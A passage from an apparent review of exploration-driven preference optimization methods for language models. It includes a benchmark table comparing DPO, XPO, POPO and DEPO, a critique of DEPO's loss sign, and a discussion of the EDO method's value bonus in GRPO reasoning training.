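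The experiments used the same base model and reward model as SE-POPO. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the program that passed more tests won the comparison. The table gives the results after three rounds. Its last three columns show the share of programs that were correct on the first try.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Held-out prompts, win rate (%) | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
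|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

POPO is the inner loop of SE-POPO. DEPO is ahead throughout, most clearly on easy and medium programming problems. The radius seems unlikely to be responsible. The training loss evaluates the bonus on stored responses, so b is a constant and can change only the strength of the gradient. At the recommended setting, a typical b is 0.02, which changes the gradient by at most about 2%. The printed loss also has the opposite sign from the derivation and would make the sampler's responses more likely. If the code follows the printed loss, the gains must come from something else.

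### Reward biasing in reasoning training

Models that solve math problems often produce many attempts, then select an answer by majority vote or with a reward model. This works best when the attempts differ, but reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few solutions. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the value term to counteract this concentration. Bo Dai co-wrote both this paper and the VPO paper.

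Their method (EDO) uses VPO's calibrated value with the previous round's policy as the calibration policy, so the bonus lowers the probability of solutions that the previous version of the model tended to give. Li and Yan also let the calibration policy follow the learner, but they do so to prevent VPO's lock-in.

Li and colleagues add the term to iterative DPO and to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above average. They report gains of 1.0 to 1.3% over the strongest baselines on three reasoning benchmarks and an average gain of 1.5% on five tasks unlike the training data. The trained models also produced more varied solutions, and training was more stable.

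The value bonus has a different role in GRPO when a program checks the answers. The reward is then known, so there is no reward model to fit by likelihood and no uncertainty about the reward for optimism to resolve. The learner still needs to find a correct solution that it has not yet sampled, and the bonus helps only by making the samples more varied.
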